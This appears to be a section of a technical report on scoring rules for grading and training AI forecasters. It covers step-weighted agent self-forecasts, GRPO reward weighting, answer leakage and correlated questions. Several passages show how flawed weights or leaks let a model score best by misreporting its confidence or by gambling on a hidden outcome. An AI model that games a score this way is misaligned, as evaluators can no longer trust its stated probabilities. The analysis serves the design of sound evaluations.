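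Someone grading forecasts about real AI risks doesn't know the true probabilities, but might choose questions about events that a private expert panel gave less than a 1% chance. Forecasters who don't know this could look too pessimistic even if their forecasts were sensible given what they knew. The grader can fix this by telling everyone the selection rule, or by selecting only on facts that forecasters can see, such as the topic and deadline.

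### Grading an AI agent at every step

An AI agent working on a long task can forecast its own success after each step. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* scores each forecast with a member of the beta family, which includes the Brier and log scores, and gives each step a weight. The default weights favor early steps, when there is still time to intervene. In a four-step task, they are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the weights are positive and fixed in advance, an agent gets the best expected score only by forecasting honestly at every step.

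The paper tested a 31-billion-parameter model, Gemma 4, on 201 tasks from a benchmark of customer-service conversations. Its stated confidence was almost always 90%, 95% or 100%. Adjusting these numbers to match how often the model succeeded improved the average log score by 5.67 points. A popular measure of how well forecasts rank successes above failures changed by only 0.01, so it would not have revealed the problem. Even after the adjustment, the forecasts were barely better than forecasting the average success rate for every task.

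The paper's weighting method is flawed when tasks vary in length. It sets the weights after a task ends, using the number of steps the agent took, but the proof covers only tasks of a fixed length. Suppose successful attempts take 10 steps and failed ones take 30. The first forecast then has a weight of 2/11 if the agent succeeds and 2/31 if it fails. An agent that believes it has a 50% chance of success gets the best expected score by reporting about 74%. Basing the weights on the maximum number of steps would avoid this.

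### Training one model on five honest scores

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* compared five copies of the open model GPT-OSS-120B, each trained on a different strictly proper score, using 7,076 questions about news events. It tested the copies on another 965 questions, asking each question five times.

The five scores were the log score, the Brier score, the spherical score and two beta-family scores. The spherical score is the probability given to what happened divided by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the forecast probability. The beta score with α = 2 and β = 8 puts most of its threshold weight on low probabilities, and the one with α = β = 8 puts most of it near 50%. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

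| Trained on | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Calibration error | Average length of answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta (2, 8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta (8, 8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 2,692 |
| No extra training | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 663 |

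All five kinds of training improved the Brier score and made the model use low probabilities much more often. The shift to low probabilities was sensible because only 28.5% of the test events happened. The copy trained on the beta (8, 8) score remained poorly calibrated, perhaps because that score barely distinguishes between probabilities far from 50%.

The small differences are not reliable. When the researchers trained three new copies on the log score and three on the Brier score, the log group had a slightly better average Brier score, 0.1651 versus 0.1662. A statistical breakdown of the errors did show reliable differences. The Brier-trained copies captured more useful information, while the log-trained copies had less bias and less random noise.

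Training on a score also didn't reliably produce the best model by that score. On the main test, the log-trained copy did best on the beta (2, 8) score, and the Brier-trained copy did best on the spherical and beta (8, 8) scores. So a developer who wants a model that rarely misses dangers can't assume that the score used to grade it is also the best training reward. Several other choices affected the result, including a limit that kept every probability between 0.1% and 99.9%. With that limit, a model couldn't learn from the training to tell a risk of one in ten thousand from one in a thousand.

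### What a question weight does during training

Developers often train language models with a method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets a reward. Training then makes answers with a positive "advantage" more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives the formula:

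advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. The five-score experiment used this variant.

The rest of this subsection is this report's own derivation. Suppose a developer multiplies every reward on a question by a weight w. Under Dr. GRPO, every advantage is also multiplied by w, so the question contributes w times as much to the gradient. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is also multiplied by w, so the weight cancels out. The table shows this for four answers to a question that resolved yes, with the negative Brier score as the reward.

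| Forecast | Reward | Dr. GRPO, weight 1 | Dr. GRPO, weight 10 | GRPO, either weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.81 | −0.285 | −2.85 | −1.19 |
| 20% | −0.64 | −0.115 | −1.15 | −0.48 |
| 30% | −0.49 | +0.035 | +0.35 | +0.15 |
| 60% | −0.16 | +0.365 | +3.65 | +1.53 |

Giving the weapons question a weight of 100 would therefore have no effect for a developer using GRPO. The developer could avoid this problem by applying the weight after the division.

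But the division causes a worse problem, because it acts as a weight that depends on the outcome. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and the model gives two answers, 10% and 5%. With only two answers, GRPO always gives the better one an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however small the difference. The 5% answer is better whenever the event doesn't happen, so its average advantage is 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8. Training therefore pushes the model towards 5%, and by the same logic towards 0%. Dr. GRPO gives the 10% answer the higher average advantage, as it should.

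With larger groups of similar forecasts, the average push under GRPO is proportional to 2q − 1, where q is the true probability. This pushes forecasts towards 0% for events less likely than not and towards 100% for events more likely than not, which is the same fault as in the improper score from the first section. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* leaves out the division for a related reason, to keep the rewards on the scale of the proper score.

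The distortion doesn't arise if the target is a probability instead of an outcome. Levy, for example, trained models to match the current prices of 512 Polymarket questions. For a given question, the same forecast earns the best reward every time, so the division can't push the model to an extreme. The division does still cancel any weight on the reward.

Even under Dr. GRPO, a moderate weight does little to offset the small advantages on tail questions. Suppose a group's forecasts are 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and the event doesn't happen. With Brier rewards, the advantages are typically about 1,500 times smaller than those in the table. With log rewards, they are about 90 times smaller than log rewards would give for the table's forecasts. Switching to the log score would therefore help more than applying a weight of 10.

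Developers can also show the model an important question more often. Under Dr. GRPO, showing it 100 times has roughly the same total effect as giving it a weight of 100, as long as the model changes little between repetitions. Repetition also works under GRPO. It takes 100 times as much computing as showing the question once, but it spreads the effect over many training steps. In a batch of 32 questions with otherwise similar rewards, one question with a weight of 100 would have about three-quarters of the total influence on the model. Many developers cap the size of each training step, so the large weight would also reduce the influence of the other 31 questions.

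Neither method provides more evidence. Each question still has only one outcome, and a model that sees it 100 times may memorize it. Writing 100 different questions about biological risk is much better than repeating one. With either method, developers must choose the important questions without looking at the answers, because giving extra weight to incidents that happened would train the model to exaggerate the risk.

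### Why unequal weights make other flaws worse

Researchers often test AI models on events that happened after the models' training data ends, but information about the outcomes can still reach the models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. The wording of questions can also give answers away. On one set of yes-or-no questions generated from news reports, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time.

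Suppose a leak gives an AI model the answer to one of 100 questions, and the model would otherwise have said 50%. With equal weights, the leak improves its average Brier score by 0.0025. If that question has a weight of 100 and the others have a weight of 1, the leak improves the average by 0.126, which is more than enough to put a mediocre model first. Answers to important questions may also be the most likely to leak, because people write so much about important events afterwards.

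Correlated questions create another problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a model forecasting 2025 US politics as of a date before the 2024 election. An honest forecaster allows for both possible winners. A model that assumes one of them will win, and answers every question accordingly, does very well half the time. If researchers test many models, the highest-scoring one probably made a lucky assumption.

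AI risk questions could easily share a hidden cause like this. Suppose ten questions all depend on whether some new training method works, which has a 50% chance. Each question has a 90% chance of resolving yes if the method works and a 10% chance if it doesn't. An honest forecaster says 50% on each and scores 0.25. A gambler who says 90% on all ten averages 0.09 if the method works and 0.73 if it doesn't. Now suppose the honest forecaster also scores 0.03 better on each of 90 other questions. With equal weights, the honest forecaster can expect to win even if the method works. If each of the ten AI questions counts ten times as much as each of the others, the gambler can expect to win by about 0.07 on the weighted average when the method works.

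*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* suggests testing models over several separate periods, since a model that gambles is unlikely to be lucky in all of them. The grader must change both the date the forecasts start and the date the questions resolve. Otherwise the same hidden event could still decide all the results.

Wrong resolutions matter most for rare events. The paper cites an error rate of 1% to 5% when an AI search tool resolves questions. If a grader records the wrong answer 2% of the time, whatever the true answer is, a forecaster who believes an event has a 0.1% chance gets the best expected score by reporting about 2.1%. Errors do more harm on heavily weighted questions, because a single false "yes" can decide the ranking. A grader with limited time should therefore check the answers to the most heavily weighted questions by hand.

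Training can also leak answers from one question to another. A model trained on a question about who won an election has an unfair advantage if it next trains on a question about who won the primaries. Putting the questions in date order helps, but it teaches the model to forecast only a short way ahead. Giving a question extra weight could make the leak worse. If developers repeat a question about an AI-assisted attack 100 times, the model may learn that the attack happened and use that to answer every related question in the training set.
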